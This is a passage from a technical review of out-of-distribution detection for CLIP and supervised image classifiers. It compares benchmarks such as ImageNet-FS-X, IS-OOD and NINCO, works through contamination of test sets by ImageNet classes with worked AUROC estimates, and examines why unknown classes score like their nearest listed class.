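Style may not explain the whole change, since OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD also differ in their classes. The classes in ImageNet-OOD are siblings of the listed classes, and this closeness alone could reduce some detectors' advantage. The results on ImageNet-R and on untrained networks do not have this problem, so they are stronger evidence that these detectors react to style.

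None of the 13 classifiers is a CLIP model. CLIP's training images presumably include many drawings and poor photographs, so these results may not apply to CLIP.

### CLIP detectors on changed styles

ImageNet-FS-X, the companion to ImageNet-X, tests CLIP directly. Noda and colleagues kept the ImageNet-X class split and added pictures from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of test photographs for the same classes. Earlier full-spectrum tests changed the style of only the ID pictures. In ImageNet-FS-X, the ID pictures and the outliers have the same mix of styles, so a detector can't tell them apart by style alone.

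| Detector | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPN-A | 77.08 | 69.81 | 7.27 |
| CoOp (few-shot) | 76.63 | 69.41 | 7.22 |
| NegPrompt (few-shot) | 80.95 | 75.14 | 5.81 |
| MCM | 74.32 | 68.83 | 5.49 |
| LoCoOp (few-shot) | 73.74 | 68.40 | 5.34 |
| EOE | 77.07 | 71.76 | 5.31 |
| IDPrompt (few-shot) | 67.42 | 62.28 | 5.14 |
| GL-MCM | 75.36 | 70.79 | 4.57 |
| NegLabel | 72.15 | 68.50 | 3.65 |

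Every detector gets worse, by an average of 5.9 points for the four few-shot methods and 5.3 for the other five. Noda and colleagues conclude that few-shot methods drop more because they learn from pictures in one style. The evidence for this is thin, since the difference is small and CLIPN-A, which uses no pictures of the ID classes, drops the most.

The detectors rank in nearly the same order on both tests. The rank correlation is 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order, and NegPrompt is first on both and IDPrompt last. The simpler ImageNet-X would therefore have led to nearly the same choice of detector for close classes.

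Two effects could cause the drop. CLIP may recognise classes less well in drawings and damaged pictures, or an unusual style may lower the scores of known and unknown classes alike. The second effect can lower AUROC on its own. Suppose a photograph of a listed class scores 0.30 and one of an unlisted class scores 0.26, while drawings of the same two classes score 0.24 and 0.20. The detector separates the classes perfectly within each style, but AUROC over all four images is only 75% because the drawing of the listed class scores below the photograph of the unlisted one. The published averages do not show which effect matters more.

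### Does CLIP notice style or ignore it?

Two further papers seem to disagree about this. In *Detecting Covariate Shifts with Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Heng and Soh (2025) try to detect the change of style itself. Their benchmark, ImageNet-CS, contains six collections derived from ImageNet in which the classes stay the same but the pictures look different. Without training for the task, CLIP detected these changes better than supervised methods did. But in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that noise and other common image damage had little effect on how well CLIP-based detectors reject outliers.

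Both results can be true because they measure different things. Heng and Soh compare changed pictures of known classes with ordinary ones, so even a small, consistent fall in the score counts as a detection. Lee and colleagues compare known classes with outliers from iNaturalist, SUN (a collection of scenes), Places and Textures. Most of these sets are very different from the known classes, so a known class's score can fall a good deal before it reaches the outliers' scores.

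In the opening invented example, the maximum cosine was 0.30 for the dalmatian, 0.27 for the Great Pyrenees and 0.19 for the plate of food. If noise lowers the dalmatian's score to 0.26, the detector still ranks it well above the food but below the Great Pyrenees. A detector that can still separate distant outliers under noise therefore may not separate close ones, which is consistent with the drop on ImageNet-FS-X.

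Detection can stay stable even when CLIP picks the wrong class. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy at 70.11% on ImageNet-1K, 64.82% on ImageNet-R and 44.39% on ImageNet-C. If CLIP mistakes a noisy image of a dalmatian for another listed breed, the image still matches a name on the list, so the detector can correctly accept it.

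Lee and colleagues found much more sensitivity to the text. Their detector compares each picture with the class names and with general phrases such as "an unrelated object". Rewording the prompts changed its performance markedly, and corrupting the text made it worse. Two teams can therefore get different results from the same pictures and CLIP model if they word their prompts differently.

The same paper argues that text helps CLIP recognise new concepts in pictures that look ordinary. This is plausible, but the paper's four standard outlier sets all come from outside ImageNet. They mix new classes with new image styles, so results on them cannot show whether the claim is true.

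### Grading class and style with CLIP features

Long and colleagues' benchmark, IS-OOD, grades each picture on two scales instead of sorting pictures into ID and OOD by label. It uses CLIP to measure how far the picture's content is from ImageNet-1K and, separately, how far its style is.

They first learned a way to split a CLIP vector into a class half and a style half. They trained on texts only, because it is easy to change one part of a sentence. For example, "a photo of a dog" and "a sketch of a dog" differ in style, while "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a gasket" differ in class. Training adjusted a rotation of the vector space until the first half of the rotated vector changed more with class and the second half changed more with style. Because CLIP gives matching texts and pictures similar vectors, they then applied the same rotation to pictures.

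The class distance of a picture $x$ is its distance to the nearest ID picture $z$, measured on the class halves alone:

$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{z \in \text{ID}} d\bigl(I_{\text{sem}}(x),\, I_{\text{sem}}(z)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity. The style distance is computed the same way from the other half. In practice, the team used the tenth-nearest ID picture to reduce noise. They divided each distance into eight levels, sorting the 11.6 million ImageNet-21K pictures into 64 groups. Because styles vary little within ImageNet-21K, they also generated a second set of pictures in 51 artistic styles.

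The split works fairly well. CLIP classified 67.49% of ImageNet-1K pictures correctly using only the class half of the vector, compared with 70.11% using the full vector. With only the style half, it classified 7.31% correctly. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the style half still carries some information about class.

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50. The table shows how many AUROC points five of them gain or lose, on average, for each step up a scale.

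| Detector | ImageNet-21K, class | ImageNet-21K, style | Generated, class | Generated, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| KNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +3.52 | +0.75 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |

On ImageNet-21K, class distance matters most, and an unusual style makes outliers slightly harder to reject. This appears to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found supervised detectors more sensitive to style than to class, but ImageNet-21K contains few strong changes of style, while ImageNet-R and the sketches contain many. On the generated pictures, where styles are stronger, four of the five detectors in the table reject outliers better as the style becomes more unusual. For Mahalanobis, style has a slightly larger effect than class. Comparisons between the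 effects of class and style are rough, since one step of class distance need not equal one step of style distance. Detectors may also respond to traces left by the image generator.

IS-OOD treats every test picture as an outlier, so it never checks whether a detector accepts a listed class in a new style. Yang and colleagues found some of the largest effects when they tested this.

In IS-OOD, distant classes also tend to look different, even within ImageNet-21K. At the highest class level, only 898 pictures fall into the lowest style level and 38,703 into the highest. At the lowest class level, 472,201 fall into the lowest style level and none into the highest. A near-far comparison within a single photo collection therefore does not fully separate class shift from style shift. Part of the correlation between class and style levels may come from the class information left in the style half.

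#### Would this be circular for a CLIP detector?

Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee", and in their own experiments it is one, because all the detectors they tested use a ResNet-50. With MCM or another CLIP score, the same model would grade the test pictures and then take the test. A rotation leaves the similarity between two vectors unchanged, so for vectors of length 1 CLIP's cosine is the sum of a class part and a style part:

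$$I(x)\cdot T(t) = I_{\text{sem}}(x)\cdot T_{\text{sem}}(t) + I_{\text{cov}}(x)\cdot T_{\text{cov}}(t)$$

If CLIP places an unknown breed close to a known one, IS-OOD gives the unknown breed's pictures a low class distance, and MCM probably gives them a high score for the same reason. MCM's mistakes would then be concentrated at the low distance levels, where they look like borderline cases, and its results at the high levels would look better than they should. This circularity is only partial, because IS-OOD compares pictures with pictures while MCM compares pictures with names. Measuring distance with an unrelated model, or with WordNet as in ImageNet-X, would still be safer for testing CLIP detectors.

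The formula also suggests that MCM may depend less on style than the maximum cosine. If all class names appear in the same sentence, the style part of the sum should be almost the same for every name. Softmax shares do not change when all cosines shift by the same amount, so this part should mostly cancel in MCM but remain in the maximum cosine. Style can still lower MCM, because the picture's vector has a fixed length and a larger style half leaves a smaller class half. This reasoning relies on an approximate split and would need a direct test.

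### When the list is dog and vehicle, is a cat a new class?

All these experiments assume that we can tell a new class from a new variety of a known class. The training data for the earlier dog-and-vehicle classifier doesn't determine whether a cat belongs with the dogs.

Step 4 in the construction of ImageNet-OOD deals with this problem. For every pair of ImageNet-1K classes, Yang and colleagues found the common ancestor in WordNet, then broadened each class to the level just below such an ancestor. They removed candidates that fell inside a broadened class. Whether a picture counts as an outlier can therefore depend on which other classes are on the list of known classes. If the list contains only dog and vehicle, their common ancestor is so general that "dog" expands to cover cats, and a cat is not an outlier. If the list also includes fox, the nearest common ancestor of dog and fox is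 "canine", so "dog" keeps its narrow meaning and a cat belongs to a new class.

For CLIP, the names have a meaning before anyone writes a list. CLIP learned the words "dog" and "cat" from captions, and by the definition used for CLIP-based detection a cat is an outlier whenever no listed name covers it. The scores do not fully reflect this definition, however. With two names, MCM depends only on the difference between the two cosines:

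$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|s_1(x) - s_2(x)|/\tau}}$$

Suppose a picture of a dog has cosines of 0.29 with "dog" and 0.18 with "vehicle", and a picture of a cat has 0.25 and 0.14. Both differences are 0.11, so MCM gives the two pictures the same score, while the maximum cosine ranks the dog higher. On this list, MCM measures how much more a picture resembles a dog than a vehicle. A trained classifier might have learned a similar distinction between animals and vehicles.

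Long and colleagues set no cutoff for when a class counts as new, and report results by degree of shift instead. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which no single grain of sand marks the point where a heap stops being a heap. One of their examples is "African bush elephant", which has a different label from the listed "African elephant" but hardly counts as a new kind of object. Their approach still requires deciding what counts as content. They count beach and snow as classes, as ImageNet-21K does, although other collections treat them as backgrounds. A detector in use also still needs a threshold, because it has to accept or reject each picture. The right choice for the cat depends on whether the user needs to recognise dogs or only to keep animals apart from vehicles.

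## How many test outliers show a class the detector knows?

In many standard test sets for ImageNet-1K, between 20% and 60% of the supposed outliers show one of its classes. If a detector recognises that class and accepts the picture, the benchmark counts this as an error. This problem, called ID contamination, is much more common in SSB-hard than in the distant sets that Noda and colleagues pooled, so it probably makes the gap between close and distant outliers look larger than it is. But it does not explain the whole gap, because zero-shot CLIP has an AUROC of only about 75% on NINCO, whose makers checked every picture for ImageNet-1K classes.

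### What the audit found

For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random pictures from each test set for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, leaving out pictures they could not decide on. The table shows how many of the remaining pictures contained such an object.

| Test set | Share with a listed class | Example: outlier label, listed class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | hayfield, hay |
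| Species | 57.0% | fungi, mushroom |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | – |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | – |
| Galil and colleagues' outliers | 38.2% | orange tree, orange |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD (not the same as ImageNet-OOD) | 32.1% | king vulture, vulture |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | organ pipe, organ |
| Textures | 25.6% | honeycombed, honeycomb |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | pickle, cucumber |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | – |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% | – |

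Some of this contamination is categorical, meaning the outlier class itself overlaps with a listed one. For example, every king vulture is a vulture, and "vulture" is on the list. The rest is incidental, meaning the class is new but some of its pictures also show a listed object. Pictures of table knives sometimes include a plate, and many of the pictures labeled "striped" in Textures show zebras.

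Checking class names does not catch every overlap. The Places subset has 50 categories that its makers selected as absent from ImageNet-1K, but these include cornfield and lagoon, even though corn, seashore and lakeshore are listed classes. Checking WordNet's hierarchy also misses overlaps. It does not place "police dog" above or below any other dog class, although most police dog pictures show German shepherds, a listed breed. After an earlier team removed four overlapping categories from Textures, 20.0% of the remaining pictures still showed a listed class.

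The rates come from small samples, so the SSB-hard rate has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The rate may also depend on how one treats unclear pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues released the clean part of each sample, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) counts 208 pictures in the SSB-hard part. At a contamination rate of 41.6%, 208 clean pictures go with about 148 contaminated ones, which leaves 44 of the 400 sampled pictures unaccounted for. *In or Out?* reports that at most 6.7% of any sample was unclear, or about 27 pictures, so Bitterwolf and colleagues may have applied a stricter rule to the release than to the published rates.

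### Why a better model can get a worse score

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classifiers, a Vision Transformer (ViT) and the weaker ResNet-50. Both score a picture by its largest softmax probability and accept it if that score is at least 38%, the threshold at which 95% of ID pictures pass.

One test picture shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not a listed class, with oranges in the background. The ViT recognises the oranges, which are a listed class, and accepts the picture, so the benchmark counts a false positive. The ResNet-50 mistakes the bat for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejects the picture, and the benchmark counts this as a success. Another picture shows a pole beside an empty desert road. The benchmark penalises the ViT for recognising the pole and credits the ResNet-50, which recognises nothing with any confidence.

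Removing the contaminated pictures therefore lowers the measured error, and can lower it more for the better detector. On Species, the ViT's false positive rate fell by 25.6 points with the softmax score and 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the training classes. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points.

Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the comparison with EVA02-L, a more recent supervised classifier, and 21 detection scores. The lowest FPR@95 averaged 22.6% on the eleven full test sets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. It fell from 33.1% to 24.0% on SSB-hard and from 1.2% to 0.5% on iNaturalist. These differences are approximate because they picked the best detection score separately for each full set and each cleaned sample, and the samples contain only 151 to 383 images.

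### How much of MCM's gap could contamination explain?

EVA02-L is not a CLIP model, but a rough calculation can show how much contamination might matter for MCM. The estimate below, which is not a published result, starts from the pooled close set of Noda and colleagues, on which MCM scored 63.72%.

Suppose that a share $p$ of the outliers show a listed class and score just like ordinary ID pictures. A random ID picture then scores higher than one of them half the time. If $A$ is the AUROC on the genuine outliers, the benchmark reports

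$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} = (1-p)\,A + 0.5\,p$$

SSB-hard makes up 89.3% of the pool if both sets are complete. With 41.6% contamination in SSB-hard and none in NINCO, $p$ is about 0.371. Solving for $A$ gives

$$A = \frac{0.6372 - 0.5 \times 0.371}{1 - 0.371} \approx 0.718$$

MCM's score on close outliers would therefore rise from 63.7% to about 72%, still far below its 90.5% on distant ones. The distant sets also contain some listed classes, mainly in Textures. Weighted by size, the three sets have a contamination rate of about 7.7%. The same formula raises the distant score to about 94%, so the gap between the two scores shrinks from 27 points to 22.

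This correction is probably too large. If the listed object is small or half hidden, the picture may score lower than an ordinary ID picture. A random ID picture then scores higher than a contaminated one with some probability $B$ above 0.5, and the formula becomes

$$A = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} - p\,B}{1-p}$$

With $B$ at 0.6, MCM's corrected score is only 66%. If contaminated pictures score as low as the genuine outliers, removing them doesn't change MCM's score. The corrected score could exceed 72% only if contaminated pictures scored higher than ordinary ID pictures, which seems unlikely when the ID object is in the background.

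The CLIPN-A result also suggests that the simple version of the formula is wrong. Under that version, a detector that separated all genuine outliers perfectly would score at most $1 - p/2$, or 81.4%, on this pool, but Noda and colleagues report 82.51% for CLIPN-A. Either CLIPN-A gives contaminated pictures lower scores than ordinary ID pictures, the audit's rate is too high for this pool, or the reported result is inaccurate.

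### Detectors that beat the supposed minimum

If contaminated pictures score like ordinary ID pictures, as assumed above, FPR@95 also has a minimum. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID pictures would accept 95% of the contaminated ones too, so the false positive rate on SSB-hard could not fall below 0.95 × 41.6%, or 39.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues similarly point out that even a perfect detector would have a measured error well above zero on most of these sets.

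Yet EVA02-L reaches 33.1% on SSB-hard, which is below the minimum. It also falls below the minimum on eight of the other ten sets in the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues. The table shows six of these nine sets, in percent.

| Test set | Supposed minimum | Lowest FPR@95, full set | Lowest FPR@95, cleaned sample | Contaminated pictures accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 56.5 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 36 |
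| Species | 54.2 | 40.2 | 15.1 | 59 |
| SSB-easy | 50.7 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 50 |
| SSB-hard | 39.5 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 46 |
| Galil and colleagues' outliers | 36.3 | 13.8 | 9.0 | 22 |
| Textures | 24.3 | 21.2 | 9.7 | 55 |

The first and last columns of figures are calculations from the published rates. For SSB-hard, no score accepted fewer than 24.0% of the clean outliers, so the score that did best on the full set must have accepted at least that many. The rest of its false positives come from contaminated pictures:

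$$\frac{33.1 - 0.584 \times 24.0}{0.416} \approx 46$$

So EVA02-L accepts at most about 46% of the contaminated pictures, compared with 95% of ordinary ID pictures. This bound is approximate because the samples are small, but it is far below 95%.

The 33.1% is therefore consistent with the audit. EVA02-L gets below the minimum by rejecting pictures that it should accept under the audit's rule. A detector that followed the rule perfectly would have a false positive rate of about 40% on SSB-hard and would rank below EVA02-L.

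This happens with more than one classifier. A detector that treats contaminated pictures as ordinary ID pictures cannot exceed 79.2% AUROC on SSB-hard. Seven of the eight supervised models that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested beat that limit with their best detection score, and EVA02-L reaches 92.7%. The eighth, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K, reaches 78.3%.

There are at least two possible reasons why some models beat the AUROC limit. They may overlook listed objects in the background, or they may have learned to distinguish objects that the audit counts as the same class. EVA02-L was trained on labelled pictures from ImageNet-21K, the collection SSB-hard comes from, so it may have learned "rainbow lorikeet" as a separate class from "lorikeet", although the audit counts one as the other. But ImageNet-21K labels cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the models that beat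 the limit, DINOv2 and DINOv3, learned from unlabelled pictures and had only a linear probe trained on ImageNet-1K.

For CLIP-type models, the published averages allow a rougher estimate. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran MCM with eight such models, and on average it accepted 53.1% of the outliers in the combined cleaned samples. On the full versions of the same eleven sets, weighted in the same proportions, it accepted about 59%. If genuine outliers are about equally hard in the more and less contaminated sets, this difference implies that MCM accepts roughly three quarters of the contaminated pictures. Contaminated pictures would then score lower than ordinary ID pictures but higher than genuine outliers. If the same is true of SSB-hard, MCM's corrected AUROC on the pooled close set is between 64% and 72%.

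### Do contaminated classes collect at the hardest levels?

Contamination may also affect the severity levels of Galil and colleagues, since 38.2% of the pictures the audit sampled from their outliers show a listed class. The hardest level contains the classes on which a model is most confident, and a class like "orange tree" could easily end up there because its pictures show oranges. If every class at that level were like this, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC near 50%, and the actual models do score close to chance there.

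This is inferred from how the procedure works rather than measured, and some evidence is against it. A class that shows a listed object should be hard for every good model, but the difficulty of Galil and colleagues' classes varied widely between models. EVA02-L also accepts at most about 22% of the contaminated pictures from their benchmark, so it is not confident about most of them. Categorical contamination can raise the average confidence for a whole class, but incidental contamination has little effect on it if only a few pictures show the listed object.

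Someone could easily test this by hand-checking a sample of pictures from each level. Until then, CLIP's weak result at the hardest level is poor evidence of how it handles close classes, because in some of the "errors" there, it may have correctly recognized a class it knows.

### What should count as a known object?

Categorical contamination is mostly uncontroversial. For example, if "vulture" is on the class list, a detector should accept a king vulture. Incidental contamination is harder to judge, because the right answer for the flying fox with the oranges depends on what the user wants from the picture.

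Bitterwolf and colleagues use a strict rule: a picture is not an outlier if any listed object is visible, even in the background. They argue that a looser rule might penalise a later model for recognising an object that current models miss. The strict rule makes sense for software that tags everything in a photograph. But if the software has to name the main subject, accepting the bat as an orange is a mistake, and a benchmark should count it as one. ImageNet-1K classifiers usually give one label per picture, which fits the main-subject rule better.

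The published rates combine both kinds of contamination, so they do not show how much of SSB-hard's 41.6% would remain under a main-subject rule. Many of EVA02-L's rejections on SSB-hard are reasonable if a large part of that contamination is incidental, but they are errors that the benchmark counts as correct if most of it is categorical.

People also disagree about whether a given picture shows a listed class. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 474 pictures from ImageNet-1K's validation set that an earlier labelling project had marked as showing no listed class. Their annotators confirmed 205 as outliers, found a listed class in 197 and could not decide on the other 72. These pictures are much harder than average, so disagreement on ordinary test sets should be smaller, but two careful teams could still report quite different contamination rates for the same set.

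The wording of class names also matters with CLIP. WordNet gives several terms for some classes, and the audit left out pictures that fit only some of a class's terms. A CLIP detector still has to score those pictures, and it uses only the name the user supplies. CLIP papers often take these names from an edited list. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues give the example of "vault", which appears on the edited list as "vaulted or arched ceiling". A picture might fit one wording and not the other, so an audit for CLIP should ideally use the same names as the detector.

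### How NINCO keeps listed classes out

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") because they concluded that no automatic filter could produce a test set that was both clean and hard. A filter that could find every object from an ImageNet class would already solve the problem the test set is meant to pose.

They began with candidate classes rather than individual pictures. Of the final 64 classes, 35 come from Species, 7 from the food collection Food-101, and 4 each from Caltech-101 (everyday objects) and MYNursingHome (nursing-home objects). Another 3 come from Places and 1 from ImageNet-21K. The team collected pictures for the other 10 from iNaturalist, Flickr and other websites.

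For each candidate, they checked WordNet's definitions, iNaturalist's biological classification and Wikipedia. A candidate passed only if none of the terms WordNet gives for any listed class applied to it. The Sumatran orangutan fails because one listed class has the terms "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The Latin name refers only to the Bornean species, but "orangutan" includes the Sumatran one. The northern elephant seal passes because it lacks the external ears that distinguish sea lions, the nearest listed class.

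The team then inspected every picture in the remaining classes themselves. They removed a picture if any part of a listed object was visible, if they were unsure, or if the outlier itself was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. Because 1,000 classes are hard to remember, they displayed each picture with the five listed classes that a ViT ranked most likely. After the removals, 5,879 pictures remained.

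The ViT's suggestions might have introduced a slight bias. If the inspectors missed a listed object, the ViT had probably missed it too, so the remaining contamination would lower the scores of ViT-like models less than those of other models. The effect should be small, because people checked each picture. A more important limitation is that the team deliberately chose classes they expected to be challenging. NINCO can show that detectors struggle with certain unknown classes, but a detector's average score on it does not represent performance on unknown classes in general.

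### Does the gap survive on clean pictures?

The gap shrinks on clean pictures but does not disappear. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured 75.06% for zero-shot CLIP on NINCO and 88.54% on iNaturalist. NINCO contains no listed classes if the inspection worked, and iNaturalist contains very few, so contamination can hardly explain this difference of more than 13 points.

Other teams obtained similar results on NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each of the 64 classes and averaged the results, so small classes count as much as large ones. MCM scored 74.9% with a ViT-B model and 81.1% with the larger ViT-L. The maximum cosine scored about one point lower with each model.

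*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares several detectors on NINCO and on ImageNet-OOD, the other large set that people cleaned by hand. All of them use CLIP ViT-B/16 with the full ImageNet-1K list. Its own method, LogitGap, subtracts the average of the next-best cosines from the best one:

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}}(x) = s_{(1)}(x) - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} s_{(j)}(x)$$

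Here $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest cosine, and $N$ is 20% of the number of classes. At a temperature of 1, MCM ranks pictures almost the same way but averages over all the class names, including hundreds unrelated to the picture. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Detector | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 73.59 | 78.33 |
| Maximum cosine | 74.35 | 78.67 |
| GL-MCM | 76.03 | 77.31 |
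| LogitGap | 76.43 | 79.95 |
| CoOp, 1 picture per class | 68.83 | 76.88 |
| CoOp, 4 pictures per class | 70.16 | 78.56 |
| ID-Like, 1 picture per class | 75.83 | 68.57 |
| ID-Like, 4 pictures per class | 71.79 | 62.40 |

None of these detectors reaches 80% on either set. ID-Like, which learns extra prompts for outliers that resemble the ID classes, does worse with four pictures per class than with one. The four detectors that need no ID pictures score within 3 points of each other on both sets, so changing how the detector combines the cosines makes little difference.

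Shortening the class list has a much larger effect, as it did on the pooled close sets. Cutting it to 100 ImageNet classes raises MCM's AUROC on NINCO from 73.59% to 89.82%.

False positive rates also show a gap. For the eight CLIP-type models of Rozumnyi and colleagues, MCM let through the following shares on average:

| Test set | FPR@95 with MCM | Share with a listed class |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 41.8% | 2.5% |
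| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| NINCO | 60.9% | None intended |
| ImageNet-OOD | 65.7% | None intended |
| SSB-hard | 78.2% | 41.6% |

Results on the two distant sets differ from those on the two hand-cleaned sets by 16 to 24 points. Contamination could account for some of the 78.2% on SSB-hard. But even if the models accept 95% of the contaminated pictures, they must still accept about 66% of the genuine outliers to reach that total. This is close to the result for ImageNet-OOD, so SSB-hard may not be much harder than the other two close sets on clean pictures.

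CLIP also compares poorly with supervised classifiers on NINCO. All 26 that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested had a higher AUROC than the zero-shot ViT-B model, even with the plain softmax score, and the lowest of the 26 scored 77.9%. The zero-shot ViT-L model scored 81.1%, about the same as a ResNet-50 at 81.5%. Both zero-shot models did well on the team's artificial test images, such as plain black or white ones, so their weakness on NINCO is not a general inability to reject unfamiliar images.

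Among the supervised detectors, a ViT with the Mahalanobis score had the lowest average error on NINCO, but it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the models often confuse with sea lions, a class on the detector's list. It also accepted 84% of the donuts, which the models tend to mistake for bagels. The fur seals can be distinguished from sea lions, since a ViT classifier with ImageNet-21K's longer class list, which includes "fur seal", labelled 92% of the same pictures correctly and only 6% as sea lions.

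## Why does an unknown class score like its closest known class?

An unknown class seems to score like its closest known class mainly because its own name is missing from the list of class names. Its images then match the closest listed name, often almost as well as that class's own images do. Similar wording in class names and missing detail in CLIP's image vectors may add to the problem, but they explain it less well.

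### A worked example with two butterflies

In an invented example, a list of 1,000 names includes "monarch butterfly" but not "viceroy", another orange and black butterfly that looks very similar. The detector scores pictures of a monarch, a viceroy and a plate of food. Each picture has a cosine of 0.20 with each of the other 999 names.

| Picture | Cosine with "monarch butterfly" | MCM, τ = 0.01 | MCM, τ = 1 |
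|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.001116 |
| Viceroy | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.001105 |
| Plate of food | 0.22 | 0.007 | 0.001020 |

For the viceroy at a temperature of 0.01, MCM is

$$\frac{e^{0.30/0.01}}{e^{0.30/0.01} + 999\,e^{0.20/0.01}} = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 999} \approx 0.96$$

The best name leads the others by 0.10, so it has about 22,000 times the weight of any one of them and far more than all 999 combined. For the plate of food, the lead is only 0.02, so the best name has just 7.4 times the weight of any other. The monarch's lead is slightly larger than the viceroy's, but this hardly matters because both shares are already close to 1.

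A temperature of 1 makes the scores almost equal without changing their order, as in the earlier example. No temperature could change the order here, because the other 999 cosines are equal.

The viceroy still scores below the monarch, so a threshold between their scores could separate these two pictures. But scores vary among pictures of the same class. Suppose the cosines for both species are normally distributed around the values above, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A random monarch then scores higher than a random viceroy only 64% of the time. A threshold that accepts 95% of monarchs also accepts 87% of viceroys. It accepts only 0.2% of plates of food if their cosines vary by the same amount.

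*CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also describes hard outliers as close to one listed class and far from the rest, so they look like in-distribution images that the model classifies confidently.

Small differences between cosine similarities are normal for CLIP. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) compared 300 video frames of students with texts for four engagement levels. The similarities all fell within a range of about 0.07, and the correct text did not have the highest similarity for any of the four levels.

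This failure is compatible with Lee and colleagues' analysis of why CLIP-based detection works. One property they identify is that ID pictures have, on average, a higher maximum cosine than outliers. If 90% of the outliers in the example were plates of food and 10% were viceroys, the outliers would average 0.228, far below the monarch's 0.31. The property would hold even though the detector accepts most viceroys.

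### Four explanations and what they predict

| Possible main cause | What we should then observe |
|---|---|
| Similar names: "monarch butterfly" shares a word with "viceroy butterfly" | Replacing the name vectors with weights learned from pictures should help a lot. |
| Missing image detail: CLIP gives both species almost the same image vector | No other way of comparing the same image vectors should separate the species. |
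| Missing name: the list contains nothing that fits a viceroy better | Deleting a correct name should cause the failure even for classes CLIP recognises, and restoring it should largely fix it. |
| Look-alike classes: the species are hard to tell apart for anyone | Classes that people can tell apart should cause little trouble. |

More than one of these causes can apply to the same picture.

### Do shared words cause it?

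Galil and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that shared words in class names are one reason for CLIP's weak results at their hardest severity levels. CLIP might match another butterfly species with "monarch butterfly" because both names contain "butterfly", even if the two species look quite different. An ordinary classifier does not use the names, so it should confuse only species that look alike.

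In the example, the text encoder never processes "viceroy butterfly" because that name is not on the list. The shared word "butterfly" can therefore affect the score only through CLIP's training, which may have moved pictures of all butterflies towards texts that contain it.

Two findings may help explain why an unknown class scores like its closest known class. *MV-RAG* (2025), a paper on generating several views of an object, reports that CLIP gives almost the same score to the detailed name of a rare object as to its broader class label. If a known class has a name that rare, the detector mostly checks for the broader class, so it also accepts unknown classes within it. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) found that CLIP relies more on the overall class label than on descriptions of details, so adding a description of the monarch's wing pattern to its name might not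 help much.

However, similar name vectors are not enough to produce the failure. Let $c$ be the cosine between the vectors for the two names, and let $s_v$ and $s_m$ be a viceroy picture's cosines with "viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly". For vectors of length 1,

$$s_m \ge s_v - \sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

Suppose $s_v$ is 0.31. If $c$ is 0.9, the formula guarantees only that $s_m$ is at least −0.14, so the detector could still reject the viceroy easily. To guarantee the 0.30 in the example, $c$ would have to be at least 0.99995. Unless the two name vectors are practically identical, the result also depends on where CLIP places the picture.

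Classes with similar names do not always have similar images either. *The Lie of the Average* (2025) compared the similarity of class names with the similarity of class images in two medical collections. The rank correlation was 0.59 for eye photographs and 0.28 for skin lesions, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The linear probe tested by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues is more informative. It scores CLIP's image vectors with learned weights instead of name vectors, so shared words cannot affect it directly. On NINCO, it beat zero-shot CLIP by less than 2 points. If shared words were the main cause of the failure on ImageNet classes, the gain should have been much larger. However, the probe may have its own weaknesses, and an average over NINCO's 64 classes could hide a strong effect on a few of them.

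### Do CLIP's image vectors lack the necessary detail?

A viceroy has a black line across its hindwing that a monarch lacks. If CLIP's image encoder discards such details, no list of class names can help the detector tell the two species apart.

An unknown class may score like its closest known class because CLIP represents small visual differences weakly. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that, in industrial inspection, CLIP-type models represent the kind of object more strongly than its defects. Pictures of scratched and clean parts can therefore have similar representations. A thin line on a wing that distinguishes two classes could be missed in the same way.

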